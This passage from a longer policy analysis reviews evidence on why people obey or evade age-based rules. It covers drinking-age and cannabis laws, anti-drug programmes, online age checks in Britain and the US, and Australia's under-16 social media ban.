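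DeSimone's *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age, Alcohol Use & Injury* found that the pattern persisted in surveys from 1997 to 2014. Even when people interviewed in the month of their 21st birthday were left out, the share who had drunk in the past year rose by about six percentage points at 21, and the share who had binged rose by about eight.

Surveys may undercount drinking by people under 21, who have a reason to lie about it because it is illegal. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* instead used toxicology tests, which are harder to fake than survey answers, on drivers aged 16 to 25 who had died from their injuries. It also found a sharp change in alcohol use at 21. The researchers considered whether leaving college or starting full-time work could explain the change, but people do not all do these things when they turn 21.

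The effect of a limit of 18 is harder to predict. Today's 20-year-olds may only be postponing their drinking, in which case a lower limit would bring the harm forward without adding much to it. Carpenter and Dobkin reply that postponed drinking should cause only a brief spike in alcohol-related arrests at 21, but the increase they found lasts at least a year.

When states lowered their drinking age, alcohol-related crashes rose by 10%, and when states raised it, such crashes fell by an average of 16% among people under 21, according to *Environmental and Contextual Considerations*, a review of research on adolescent drinking. Miron and Tetelbaum are more doubtful about the law's effect in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (2009). According to a summary of their findings in Reason's *Does 21 Save Lives?*, a drinking age of 18 is associated with only about 4% more teenage drinking,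 and even that could reflect teenagers answering more honestly where drinking is legal.

The association appears mainly in states that raised their drinking age before Congress pressured them to. States that raised it to keep federal highway money may have put less effort into enforcement, or their citizens may have respected the law less. Either explanation would fit the idea that a performative restriction achieves less, but the early states also introduced other road safety measures around the same time, which could account for the difference.

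More than 100 college presidents and other officials signed the Amethyst Initiative, which called for re-examining the drinking age. According to *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2011), its central argument was that a limit of 21 leads to more dangerous drinking than a lower limit would. In the SAMHSA surveys, however, bingeing rises from 40% just before 21 to between 46 and 50% several months later, whereas one might expect it to fall after 21 if the ban made drinking more reckless.

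The review of adolescent drinking cites a national study in which people who grew up with a drinking age of 21 also drank less between 21 and 25. This is evidence against a reply the presidents could make, that the law had already taught these students to binge. Canada's drinking ages, though lower, also seem to save lives. *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control* (Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman, 2016) found that they significantly reduce deaths among young men and have much smaller effects among women.

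None of this shows that young Americans respect the drinking age, because three terms in the decision rule set out earlier fall together on a 21st birthday. Alcohol becomes easier to buy (E), the penalty disappears (pS), and so does any guilt about breaking the law (M). The jump in drinking measures their combined effect. Ease of purchase probably accounts for much of it, because bars can lose their licences for serving people under 21, whatever their customers think of the law.

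### Why some people avoid cannabis

Cannabis laws are a better test of whether people obey out of respect for the law, because some governments have barely enforced them against users. Weatherburn and Jones (2001), in *Does prohibition deter cannabis use?*, calculated that about one cannabis user in 280 in the Australian state of New South Wales appeared in a local court in 1999 charged only with using or possessing the drug. About one in 24,000 went to prison for it. If people obeyed only because they feared punishment, the law should have had almost no effect.

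Weatherburn and Jones, who worked for the state's crime statistics bureau, surveyed 579 people aged 18 to 29 by telephone. Just over half had tried cannabis. Interviewers read a list of possible reasons for not using it to people who had never used it or had not used it in the past year. They could agree with as many reasons as they liked.

| Reason for not using cannabis | Never used it | Used it, but not in the past year |
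|---|---|---|
| Dislike it, or expect to | 47% | 52% |
| Worried about health | 41% | 25% |
| It is illegal | 29% | 19% |
| Friends and family would object | 21% | 16% |
| Afraid of being caught by police | 10% | 5% |
| Afraid of prison | 10% | 4% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 5% |
| Too difficult to get | 5% | 1% |

Roughly three times as many people cited the law as cited fear of the police. Some of those who cited the law may have thought it wrong to break it, as Tyler's theory of legitimacy would predict. Others may have taken the ban as a sign that cannabis was dangerous. In the Swedish interviews in *Attitudes to Cannabis Use and Public Prevention Information Among Young Adults*, most people gave the ban as a prominent reason to abstain, and said it signalled that the drug was unhealthy.

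The psychologist Robert MacCoun had already argued in *Drugs and the Law* (1993) that fear of punishment is only one of at least seven ways in which the law affects drug use, some of them counterproductive. Standard economic models cover three: scarcer drugs, higher prices and the risk of punishment. MacCoun and Caulkins (1997), in *Examining the Behavioral Assumptions of the National Drug Control Strategy*, include among the others the appeal of forbidden fruit and the symbolic threshold that a ban creates. These effects can offset each other, so a law with no visible effect on total use might be deterring some people and tempting others.

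The percentages in the table imply that about 108 of the 579 people, or nearly one in five, gave illegality as a reason for not using cannabis. This is at best a rough guide to the law's effect, because many of them probably had other reasons too and would have abstained anyway. But people whose friends disapprove of cannabis may not realise that the law has shaped their friends' opinions.

*Reducing Cannabis Consumption* (Jones and Weatherburn, 2001), a later survey, asked current users what would make them stop. Of 223 users, 41% said they would stop if police arrested them, 62% if their workplace introduced drug testing, and 64% if they went to prison. Workplace testing came close to prison perhaps because users can expect to face a test at work, which may matter more than the severity of the punishment, as it did in the experiments with red lights. Frequent users were less likely than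 occasional users to say that an arrest would make them cut down or stop. Some users also said they would switch to other drugs, such as tobacco, if cannabis became scarce or expensive.

More recent research suggests that illegality plays a smaller part in people's decisions about drug use. According to NDARC's *Increase in cannabis consumption likely if decriminalised in Australia*, an Australian survey analysis led by Weatherburn estimated that 4.2% of people aged 14 and over who had never tried cannabis would try it if it were legal, and that 2.6% of the population would use more. These estimates rely on people's predictions of what they would do, which may be inaccurate.

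*Attitudes of Patients with Non-Psychotic Mental Disorders Towards Cannabis After Its Legalization*, a 2026 study, compared patients surveyed in 2022 with others surveyed after legalisation, in 2024 and 2025. Fear of the police had fallen, but worries about health had not changed. In both samples, about 75% had not used cannabis in the past year. Psychiatric patients have particular reasons to worry about cannabis, so these findings are not a good guide to how other people respond to legalisation.

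American teenagers who avoid marijuana seem to do so mainly because they worry about their health or do not want to get high. *Saying No to Marijuana* drew on surveys of 82,106 high school seniors between 1977 and 2005. More than 60% of those who did not expect to use marijuana in the coming year cited psychological damage, physical damage or not wanting to get high. Fewer than 25% said it was hard to get. *Passing on Pot* followed seniors for a year and found that those who had never used marijuana were more likely to keep abstaining if they feared addiction, thought that using it went against their beliefs, disliked users or had no friends who used it.

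### Legalisation and the charge of hypocrisy

*Reasons for Using Cannabis Among Adults in the United States*, published in 2026, reports significantly higher use in places where cannabis is legal for both recreation and medicine. This seems to fit the view that prohibition restrains use better than the view that disrespect for the law increases it, in which case legalisation might be expected to reduce use. But legalisation also allows shops to sell cannabis, and the states that legalised it may have had more users to begin with.

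Among high school students, however, a 2021 study of more than 1.4 million found no significant link between legalisation for adults and marijuana use, according to the Marijuana Policy Project's *Teen Marijuana Use Does Not Increase Following Marijuana Policy Reforms*. The Marijuana Policy Project campaigns for legalisation, so it has a motive to choose favourable studies, but it also quotes Nora Volkow, the director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, who told a Senate committee in 2022 that state legalisation had not been associated with an increase in adolescent use. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024, using surveys from 1993 to 2021.

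These studies test whether letting adults use cannabis sends teenagers the wrong message or makes their own ban look unfair. Neither seems to have had much effect on teenage use on average, although they could in principle have increased it while stricter age checks in licensed shops reduced it. Selling cannabis to teenagers remained illegal, so the studies do not show that a ban has no effect on them.

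Cannabis use has not obviously surged where authorities openly stopped enforcing the law, either. Weatherburn and Jones cite research showing that the Netherlands' deliberate decision to stop enforcing its ban on possession and use had little or no effect on how many people used cannabis. They also warn that Australian surveys around the time of a similar reform in South Australia were too small to detect a modest change, and that existing users might have consumed more.

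Supporters of legalisation often accuse governments of hypocrisy for punishing people who use cannabis while allowing alcohol, which may do more harm. Some experts make the same charge. The British government dismissed David Nutt as its chief drugs adviser in 2009 after he argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis. Even Weatherburn and Jones, whose findings gave some support to prohibition, describe cannabis as relatively benign compared with some legal drugs, including alcohol.

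This is an inconsistency between two laws rather than hypocrisy, because a judge who drinks wine and a student who smokes cannabis are subject to the same rules. It becomes hypocrisy if lawmakers protect alcohol because they enjoy it themselves. Some people deny that the laws are even inconsistent. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist quoted in a Hoover Institution publication, thought the law should treat drugs differently according to their moral effects as well as their physical ones. He argued that tobacco shortens a life while cocaine debases it. On this view, a ranking of health risks cannot settle whether cannabis belongs with cocaine or with wine, because that is a moral question.

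The surveys described above cannot show whether the perceived hypocrisy increases use. They mostly asked people why they abstained, which leaves out anyone who used cannabis because of that hypocrisy. Asking users would help only a little, since "alcohol is worse" is an easy justification for people who already enjoy cannabis. A better study would measure young people's opinion of the law before any of them had tried cannabis, then track who started.

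Research on people with convictions has the same problem with timing. *Cannabis policy and the burden of proof*, a paper on Western Australia, reports that a cannabis conviction reinforces disrespect for cannabis law and does not appear to deter further use. But these people were using cannabis before they were convicted, so their disrespect may have had little to do with why they continued.

### D.A.R.E. and anti-drug advertising

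Another popular claim is that drug education failed because it exaggerated. In this account, teenagers heard that cannabis would ruin their lives, saw friends smoke it without disaster, and stopped believing warnings about heroin as well. The best-known target of this criticism is Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.), which began in Los Angeles in 1983 and sent police officers into classrooms to teach children to refuse drugs.

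The original D.A.R.E. programme did not work as a way to reduce drug use. In 1994 Susan Ennett and colleagues pooled eight evaluations and found an average effect on drug use of 0.06 standard deviations. The effect on knowledge about drugs was much larger, at 0.42, so pupils were learning the lessons without acting on them. A decade later, Steven West and Keri O'Neal pooled 11 studies and found an effect of 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.08. A negative figure would mean that D.A.R.E. increased drug use. The range includes zero and excludes a large average effect in either direction, so the second meta-analysis is evidence against both a serious backfire and a useful benefit.

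The evidence for a backfire is narrower. In a six-year Illinois study published in 1998, Dennis Rosenbaum and Gordon Hanson found that suburban pupils who had taken D.A.R.E. reported slightly more drug use than those who had not. Urban and rural pupils showed no such increase. When researchers divide a sample into groups, one group can easily show a bad result by chance.

The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign gives stronger reason for concern. Congress gave it nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004, and a typical young person remembered seeing two or three anti-drug advertisements a week. Robert Hornik and colleagues interviewed a national sample of young people in four rounds between 1999 and 2004. They found no effect in most of their analyses, published in 2008. But in some comparisons, those who had seen more of the advertisements were later less determined to avoid marijuana,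 and in one they were more likely to have started using it.

This suggests that the campaign may have backfired, but the evidence is not secure. The campaign covered the whole country, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and teenagers who remember many drug advertisements may differ in other ways from those who don't. The result on starting marijuana was also on the edge of statistical significance. Even if the harm was real, distrust is only one explanation. Hornik and colleagues suggested that so many advertisements might have led young people to think that drug use was common among their peers. Reactance is another possible explanation, and neither requires teenagers to disbelieve the warnings.

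Young people also did not generally stop believing that marijuana was risky. In national surveys of high school seniors, concern about its risks was already rising by 1980, slightly before use began to fall, and for decades afterwards students still gave damage to health as one of their main reasons for not using it. Some teenagers surely caught adults exaggerating and trusted them less. To show that this led to more drug use, researchers would have to compare how exaggerated and accurate warnings affect both trust and later behaviour. The evaluations of D.A.R.E. and the media campaign instead compared people with more or less exposure to a whole programme.

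Both programmes have since changed. The media campaign adopted the slogan "Above the Influence" and presented refusing drugs as a way for teenagers to assert their independence. Michael Slater and colleagues reported in 2011 that teenagers familiar with the new advertisements were less likely to start using marijuana, although again they had not randomly assigned anyone to see them. D.A.R.E. adopted a curriculum called keepin' it REAL, which spends less time on facts about drugs and more on making decisions. In 2017 Theodore Caputi and Thomas McLellan objected that nobody had properly tested D.A.R.E.'s own version of it. William Hansen and colleagues published a favourable evaluation of the elementary school version in 2023, but they compared pupils with similar pupils elsewhere instead of assigning schools at random. The new programmes may well be better than the old ones, but the evidence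 for them is weaker than the evidence that the original D.A.R.E. made no difference.

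## Online age checks: tick boxes, face scans and identity documents

For most of the internet's history, American law gave websites a reason not to find out their users' ages.

### How the birth-date box became standard

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, requires commercial websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It applies to sites aimed at children, and to any other site with "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. Getting consent costs money, and mistakes can lead to large fines. Many general-audience sites, including Facebook, therefore banned under-13s in their terms of use, asked new users for a date of birth, and turned away those whose answer put them under 13. A child could still get an account by entering a false date, and the site's operator could then say it did not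 know the child was under 13.

*Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,007 Americans with a child aged 10 to 14. Among parents of 12-year-olds, 55% said the child had a Facebook account, as did 32% of parents of 11-year-olds and 19% of parents of 10-year-olds. Of the parents who knew that their child had joined before turning 13, 68% had helped create the account. Of those who helped, 90% knew that Facebook had a minimum age.

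Of all the parents surveyed, 89% thought Facebook should have an age limit, and the average age they proposed was 14.9, higher than the real limit. But 78% said they would let their own child join a service too young in some circumstances, such as for schoolwork or to keep in touch with relatives. Many seem to have treated the limit as a default that a sensible parent could override, and 35% of those who knew Facebook had a limit thought it was only a recommendation.

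Parents also misunderstood the purpose of the age limit. When boyd and colleagues asked why it existed, parents mentioned adult content, predators and maturity, and only two mentioned privacy. A parent who thinks the limit is about maturity has little reason to apply it to a mature 11-year-old. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had the limit only because of COPPA, and argued that younger children should have access. As a result, Facebook collected underage users' data without going through the consent process that COPPA had created, which was the opposite of what Congress intended.

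Even this weakly enforced rule may have kept some children away. In a 2011 Pew Research Center survey cited by boyd and colleagues, 45% of 12-year-olds who went online used a social network, compared with 82% of 13-year-olds. That looks like the jump in drinking at 21. But in boyd and colleagues' own survey of parents, Facebook use rose by only 14 percentage points between 12 and 13, less than the 23-point rise between 11 and 12. Parents may be more candid than children about an account at 12, so the Pew result may partly reflect children lying to the interviewer.

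### What Britain has required since 2025

Britain's Online Safety Act makes websites responsible for checking users' ages. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use must have "highly effective" age assurance if they allow pornography or content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to keep under-18s from encountering it. Sites that publish their own pornography have had a similar duty since January 2025. Ofcom judges a method by its accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. It lists seven methods that can meet the standard and rules out self-declared birth dates and tick boxes.

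The Act does not require a social media company to set a minimum age, or to enforce its own age limit with a strong check. A site for people aged 13 and over can therefore still ask for a date of birth and accept the answer. The government plans to ban under-16s from some social media services in spring 2027, as Australia has already done, but for now British children face both strict and nominal checks.

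Strict age checks have spread quickly. Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The ten most popular pornography sites in Britain all now have checks. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined one pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and announced that the site had now introduced checks. Later that month Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether the company behind Pornhub was meeting its duty to keep children away from pornography.

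### What British children think of the checks

The most detailed evidence on children comes from BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a British government-commissioned survey of 2,299 people aged 11 to 17. BMG asked them which checks they had encountered and whether each was effective at keeping people their age away from content for older users.

| Type of check | Had met it | Of those, thought it effective |
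|---|---|---|
| Identity document | 17% | 86% |
| Identification app | 14% | 79% |
| Payment card | 17% | 74% |
| Face scan | 26% | 73% |
| Date of birth | 56% | 50% |
| Tick box | 57% | 46% at most |

The two most common checks had the worst ratings, and 54% of the children who had encountered a tick box thought it ineffective. The children rating each check differed somewhat in age, since 16- and 17-year-olds were twice as likely as 11- and 12-year-olds to have encountered an identity check. Age alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

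A child can think that a check doesn't work and still see a point to the rule. Of the children who had faced a check, 56% said its purpose was to protect children from harmful or upsetting content. Among children who had got round one, almost half mentioned the risk of seeing something upsetting, and only 6% said that none of the risks on BMG's list applied to them. Many children therefore probably see the tick box as unenforced rather than pointless, though a child can recognise a danger without accepting that a website should decide who faces it.

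### How children get past them

BMG reports that 53% of children had deliberately chosen a website, app or game to avoid an age check, either because it had none (37%) or because its check was easy to pass (34%). The share who had tried to get round a check directly was also 53%, made up of 39% who had succeeded and 14% who had only failed. Choosing a service with no check is substitution and breaks no rule. Some of those services may not have needed a check, since the most common type was online games.

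The 39% mostly reflects weak checks. It includes anyone who had ever given a false birth date, even to a site for over-13s or before the law changed. About 24% of all children had got past a check by posing as someone older. Of these, 45% mentioned a false date of birth, 11% a parent's or relative's identification, 5% someone else's identification, and 6% a disguise or altered image. Together, the last three methods account for about 5% of all children, although some may not have reported what they did.

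Other surveys give very different figures. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*, 5% of children told Ofcom that they had bypassed an age check, and 16% thought they could. According to Particle.news' *UK Survey Shows Kids Bypassing Age Checks Under Online Safety Act*, a survey of 9- to 16-year-olds by the charity Internet Matters found that 32% had bypassed a check and that 26% of parents had allowed it. The gap between 5% and 39% probably has more to do with what each survey counted as a check, and over what period, than with how honestly children answered. Honesty may still matter, because most of the children in BMG's survey answered on a device that a parent had just handed to them.

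BMG's results don't show that children evade tick boxes because they think the checks are useless. The survey measured opinions and evasion at the same time, and did not report whether the children who thought a particular check useless were the ones who got past it. Evasion could instead cause the low opinion, since a child who gets past a tick box by lying learns that it doesn't work. Most likely, children have a low opinion of tick boxes and evade them because lying about their age takes no effort, even for a child who thinks the check is a good idea.

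Friends also seem to matter. At least half of the children who had got round a check learned how from people their own age, and children from the largest families succeeded more often (54%) than only children (35%). This fits the experiments in which people broke a rule more often after seeing someone else break it, but children who want to get round a check may also seek out friends who know how.

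BMG asked the children who had got round an age check what might make them less likely to do it again. The most popular answers were checks that are harder to get round or seem more accurate (44%), the threat of a permanent ban (40%) and a message to their parents (39%). A better understanding of the risks followed at 36%, and 12% said nothing would deter them. BMG stresses that practical measures came top, but their lead is small. The answers are also guesses about future behaviour, and the children had nothing to lose by saying that a stricter check would work.

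### Adults who refuse

Adults have to pass the same checks, and many don't want to. For *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues advertised a study of romantic films with adult scenes. The 1,635 American adults who signed up then learned that they had to prove their age to AgeGuardian, a company the researchers had invented. Each person got one of seven versions of the check, chosen at random. The website appeared to collect documents and photographs, but nothing left the person's device.

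| Check | Completed it |
|---|---|
| Tick box | 99% |
| Age estimate from an email address | 86% |
| Face scan | 51% |
| Identity document, with a promise to use the data only for this check and then delete it | 27% |
| Identity document, with a promise to use the data only for this check | 24% |
| Identity document, no promise | 23% |
| Identity document and a live check of the person's face | 18% |

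The people who dropped out complied with AgeGuardian's rule, which was to prove their age or go without the films. They were also adults, whom the check was supposed to let in. It would therefore be wrong to count them either as rule-breakers or as minors successfully excluded. On the open internet, some would presumably have looked for another site or given a false identity, but the experiment ended before they could.

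The tick box, the check most obviously for show, had almost perfect compliance because ticking it had no downside for these adults and didn't require them to lie. *More Data on Online Age Authentication Balk Rates* (Goldman, 2026), a blog post by a law professor who opposes compulsory age checks, reports that participants rated none of the techniques, including the stricter ones, as particularly effective. One participant joked that ChatGPT had supplied a Californian driving licence. Doubts about effectiveness therefore do not explain why 99% accepted the tick box and 23% accepted the identity check.

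*User (Non-)Compliance with Age Verification*, by Cranor, Lin and colleagues, describes a follow-up survey in which the most common reasons for discomfort were distrust of AgeGuardian or of such companies in general, and fear of what might happen to an uploaded document. Others did not want their name connected to what they watched. Yet 86% accepted the email check, even though its description, according to Goldman, said it would analyse records such as mortgages and credit cards. The check took no further effort, so people may mind handing over a document more than they mind a company looking them up. Or they may not have read the description, since only 0.86% opened the study's privacy policy.

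The promises made no significant difference. About half of the people who completed the check said the promise made them more comfortable, while most of those who refused said it changed nothing. "I never really trust what they say," one of them wrote. But each group had only about 230 people, so the rise from 23% to 27% is compatible with anything from a small fall to a gain of about 12 points, and a good explanation could still have a modest benefit.

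Fewer people would probably refuse a check for a bank account or from a familiar company. These participants stood to lose only some film clips, and they had never heard of AgeGuardian. Some may also have had no suitable document available. KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical review, points out that many people, especially minors, have no government identification. This is a serious problem for a limit of 16, because a 17-year-old who is entitled to use a service may be unable to prove it.

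### Did the laws cause mass evasion through VPNs?

A virtual private network (VPN) disguises a user's location, so someone in Manchester can appear to be in a country without age checks. The Independent reported that critics of the British law, including the politician Nigel Farage, suggested children would use VPNs to get round it.

The number of people in Britain using VPN apps each day doubled to about 1.5 million after the duties began in July 2025, then fell to 900,000 by November, according to Ofcom figures quoted by BMG Research. If use started at about 750,000, the lasting increase was roughly 150,000 people, or a fifth of the original number. The figures do not include users' ages. The Independent reported that Pornhub's British visitors fell by 31% over one month, but that count would have missed regular visitors who kept using the site through a VPN.

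Surveys of children give a better idea of how many use VPNs. In BMG's May 2026 survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, 26% had ever used a VPN and 22% had used one in the past three months. Uptake may have quickened when the law changed in July 2025. Of the children who had used a VPN, 29% had started seven to 12 months before the survey, a period that includes that July, compared with 23% in the whole year before that period. However, children are more likely to use VPNs as they get older, so in any year many users would probably have started recently.

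The most common reason these children gave for using a VPN was privacy (30%), while only 22% wanted to reach age-restricted websites, apps or games. Parents paid for the VPN in 43% of cases. In a separate question, 10% of all children said they had got past an age check by changing their apparent location, far fewer than the number who avoided services with checks.

Children may nevertheless believe that using a VPN to gamble is common. The Gambling Commission's *What do young people really know about Virtual Private Networks (VPNs)?* (2026) asked 1,020 children how many activities on a list they thought people their age had done. A random half saw an extra item about using a VPN to gamble. Their average answer was 2.23, against 2.10 for the others, which implies that about 13% believed their peers had done it. This measures children's beliefs about their peers rather than their own behaviour,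 and a difference that small could partly be chance.

In the United States, the laws come from individual states. Louisiana's took effect in January 2023, and by January 2026 the laws of 25 states required pornography sites to do more than ask visitors their age, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025. According to Lin and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission said in February 2026 that it would not take action under COPPA against sites that collect personal information only to check ages, as long as the sites limit and protect what they collect.

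Pornhub blocked visitors from most of the affected states rather than check their ages. *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025) used weekly Google data to compare searches in those states with searches elsewhere. Searches for "VPN" rose by about 47% in the week of a block, stayed higher for about 20 weeks and then faded. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and showed no sign of falling.

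Ford, an economist at a think tank, sees this as evidence that the laws are failing. The increases are real, but they show how people respond when a site shuts them out completely. An adult in Texas who was willing to show Pornhub a driving licence could not do so. A fall in searches does not show that people gave up their VPNs, because they don't need to search for one again after installing it.

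Google's data do not separate adults from minors either, but Ford's other figures allow a rough estimate. Ford estimates that about 75% of adults view pornography and about 30% of minors seek it out. Because there are far more adults, these figures imply about 25 adult viewers for each viewer aged 13 to 17. Even if those teenagers were three times as likely as adults to look for a VPN after a block, they would be only about one in ten of the people searching. A surge in VPN searches is therefore weak evidence that large numbers of children are evading the law.

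Moving to another site seems more common than using a VPN, among adults as well as children. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child protection charity, surveyed 1,469 adults. Among those who did not want to prove their age, 45% had turned to pornography sites without checks and 29% had used a VPN, according to ISPreview's *Survey Warns a Third of UK Adults Use VPNs* (2026). Newswav's *Nearly half of Britons watch porn on unregulated sites* reports that 47% of respondents said they had been watching less pornography since the rules began, though people may exaggerate this when a charity asks.

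Sites without age checks are easy to find because many sites ignore the law. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, a study of three American states, two of which required age checks, concluded that few websites complied. Visitors therefore face strict checks on some sites and none on others. Some American states have considered restricting VPNs to stop evasion, but that wouldn't affect sites that never ask for anyone's age.

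## Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The law covers ten services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, but not messaging apps such as WhatsApp or games such as Roblox. Parents cannot opt their children out.

The law requires companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, and they face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't. Children and parents face no penalty. Instagram may be breaking the law when a 14-year-old keeps an account, but the law places no duty on the teenager. Researchers still describe teenagers who stay off the platforms as complying with the ban, which is a slightly loose use of the word.

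### Fewer accounts, but almost as much use

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, published the official evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026). Researchers surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the ban, and about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. But the share using social media fell only from 86% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*.

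These figures differ partly because the law bans accounts, not use. Anyone can watch YouTube without logging in. In focus groups described in *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026), a 14-year-old said she had TikTok without an account and just couldn't like, comment or post. Other children borrow a relative's account. The regulator's definition of social media also includes apps it does not consider restricted, such as Pinterest, whose share of children grew from 16.6% to 21.8%. The gap between use and accounts was already 34 percentage points before the ban and then grew to 39.

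A study in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, followed 408 adolescents in New South Wales. Three months into the ban, more than 85% of those under 16 had used a restricted platform in the past week, most of them through their own accounts, according to Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*. But Psychiatric News reports that daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds in the study, while it rose from 80% to 89% among 16-year-olds, whom the ban does not cover. If daily use would otherwise have risen as much in the younger group as in the older one, the ban cut it by about 18 percentage points. That estimate is generous, because the sample probably included few 16-year-olds, and daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds barely changed.

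Three other groups ran surveys. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, questioned 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15 in March (reported in Fortune, 2026). Pureprofile (2026), a market research company, ran surveys in 2025 and 2026. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), an academic paper, reports on a survey of teenagers in March and April and a follow-up in June.

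| Source | Group | Measure | Before the ban | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety Commissioner | Aged 10 to 15 | Has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| The Next Web, on the same panel | Aged 10 to 15 | Uses social media | 86% | 81% |
| Fortune, on the Molly Rose survey | Aged 12 to 15, had an account before | Still has access to at least one platform | – | Over 60% |
| Boing Boing, on the *BMJ* study | Under 16 | Used a restricted platform in the past week | – | Over 85% |
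| Pureprofile | Under 16 | Uses restricted platforms | 84% | 78% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Aged 14 and 15 | Used a restricted platform in the past week | – | 64% in April, 92% in June |

The first row looks much better for the government than the others, but it counts every child, including the many who never had an account. The eSafety panel and the *BMJ* study questioned the same people before and after the ban, which makes them the best evidence of change. They may slightly understate the ban's effect, because children use social media more as they get older, so their use would probably have risen by March without a ban.

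### Children whom nobody asked

The eSafety panel also asked children why they still had accounts. The most common answer, from 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 18.2% said the platform had estimated their age incorrectly. These children kept their accounts without having to trick the platform, which means that much of what was reported in headlines as dodging the ban was passive non-compliance.

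Circumvention was also common. Of the children who still had accounts, 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or above, and fewer had used a VPN or a parent's help. But some of these children may have lied about their age long before the ban. A child who joined at ten by claiming to be 13, as many did with their parents' help in the early days of Facebook, would be 16 in the platform's records at 13. If the platform relies on those records, it has no reason to check the child's age.

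The other surveys also found that platforms left most young users' accounts in place. In the Molly Rose survey, about two-thirds said the platforms had taken "no action" over their existing accounts. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 64% of the 14- and 15-year-olds they surveyed had not had an account removed.

When platforms did act, their measures were often easy to get around. The teenagers who spoke to Nansen and colleagues described passing face scans by doing them in a dark room, wearing a Santa beard or using an older brother's face. One lost a Snapchat account but was able to log back in a week later. These stories come from 15 children, and some are second-hand, so they show what was possible rather than how often it happened.

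There was also little of the switching to alternatives that British age checks produced. None of the 15 had moved to an alternative such as Lemon8, and one said there was no other version of TikTok. In the eSafety panel, BeReal grew from 0.2% to 2.2% of children, and children used messaging apps and online games more often. Social networks are harder to replace than pornography sites because they are only useful if one's friends are on them.

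### The peer tipping point

That dependence on friends is the basis of the argument in *Why Bans Fail*. Its authors first had to estimate how many teenagers would have used the platforms without a ban, and had no survey from before it. They used Australians aged 16 to 18 as a benchmark. In the past week, 63.8% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform, compared with 87.1% of the older group, so

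compliance = 1 − 63.8/87.1 = 27%.

The result depends on the benchmark, and 87.1% may be too high because older teenagers use social media more. Compliance would be 21% if the benchmark were 16-year-olds alone, 81% of whom had used a platform, and 35% if it were American 14- and 15-year-olds. Lying seems to be a smaller problem. The researchers repeated the question using a die roll, which determined whether some respondents had to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth, so that nobody could identify an honest "yes". The estimate barely changed, at 64.5%.

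They then asked the teenagers how many of their peers would have to stop using social media before they would stop too. The average answer was about two-thirds. Since only about a quarter had stopped, the researchers predicted that compliance would fall.

An invented example shows why. Take 100 teenagers with different requirements:

- 5 will stay off whatever anyone else does.
- 10 will stay off if at least 25 of the 100 do.
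- 15 will stay off if at least 50 do.
- 60 will stay off if at least 70 do.
- 10 will never stay off.

Suppose the platforms delete some accounts and 30 teenagers are off at first. Only the first two groups, 15 people in total, are willing to stay off at that level, so the other 15 find a way back. The group that wanted 25 others off then returns too, and compliance settles at 5. If the first deletions had removed 75 teenagers, everyone except the last ten would have been willing to stay off, and compliance would have risen to 90. The tipping point between these two outcomes is 70. In general, if F(x) is the share of teenagers who would stay off when a share x of their peers do, compliance settles where F(x) = x.

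The survey doesn't support the idea that if Australia got two-thirds of teenagers off the platforms, the rest would follow. Two-thirds is the average share that respondents said would have to be off before they would stay off willingly, but the median was 80% on the version of the question that the researchers used for their main graph. With two-thirds off, fewer than half would therefore have been willing to stay off. On that version, the April data implied that the share off the platforms would settle at only one level, about 15%.

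Even the 15% is shaky, because it is based on 129 teenagers' guesses about what a typical person their age would need. When the researchers asked 43 of them what they themselves would need from people their age, the resting point was 28%. That was almost exactly the compliance rate at the time, so it would have predicted no decline. A later policy brief by Bursztyn and colleagues, using a larger sample, put the resting point in the low single digits.

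Compliance fell as predicted, at least in the team's own data. The revised paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), reports a drop from about 25% to about 5% in two months. According to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*, half of the teenagers in the June survey said they had left at least one platform and returned once they realised that most others were still using it.

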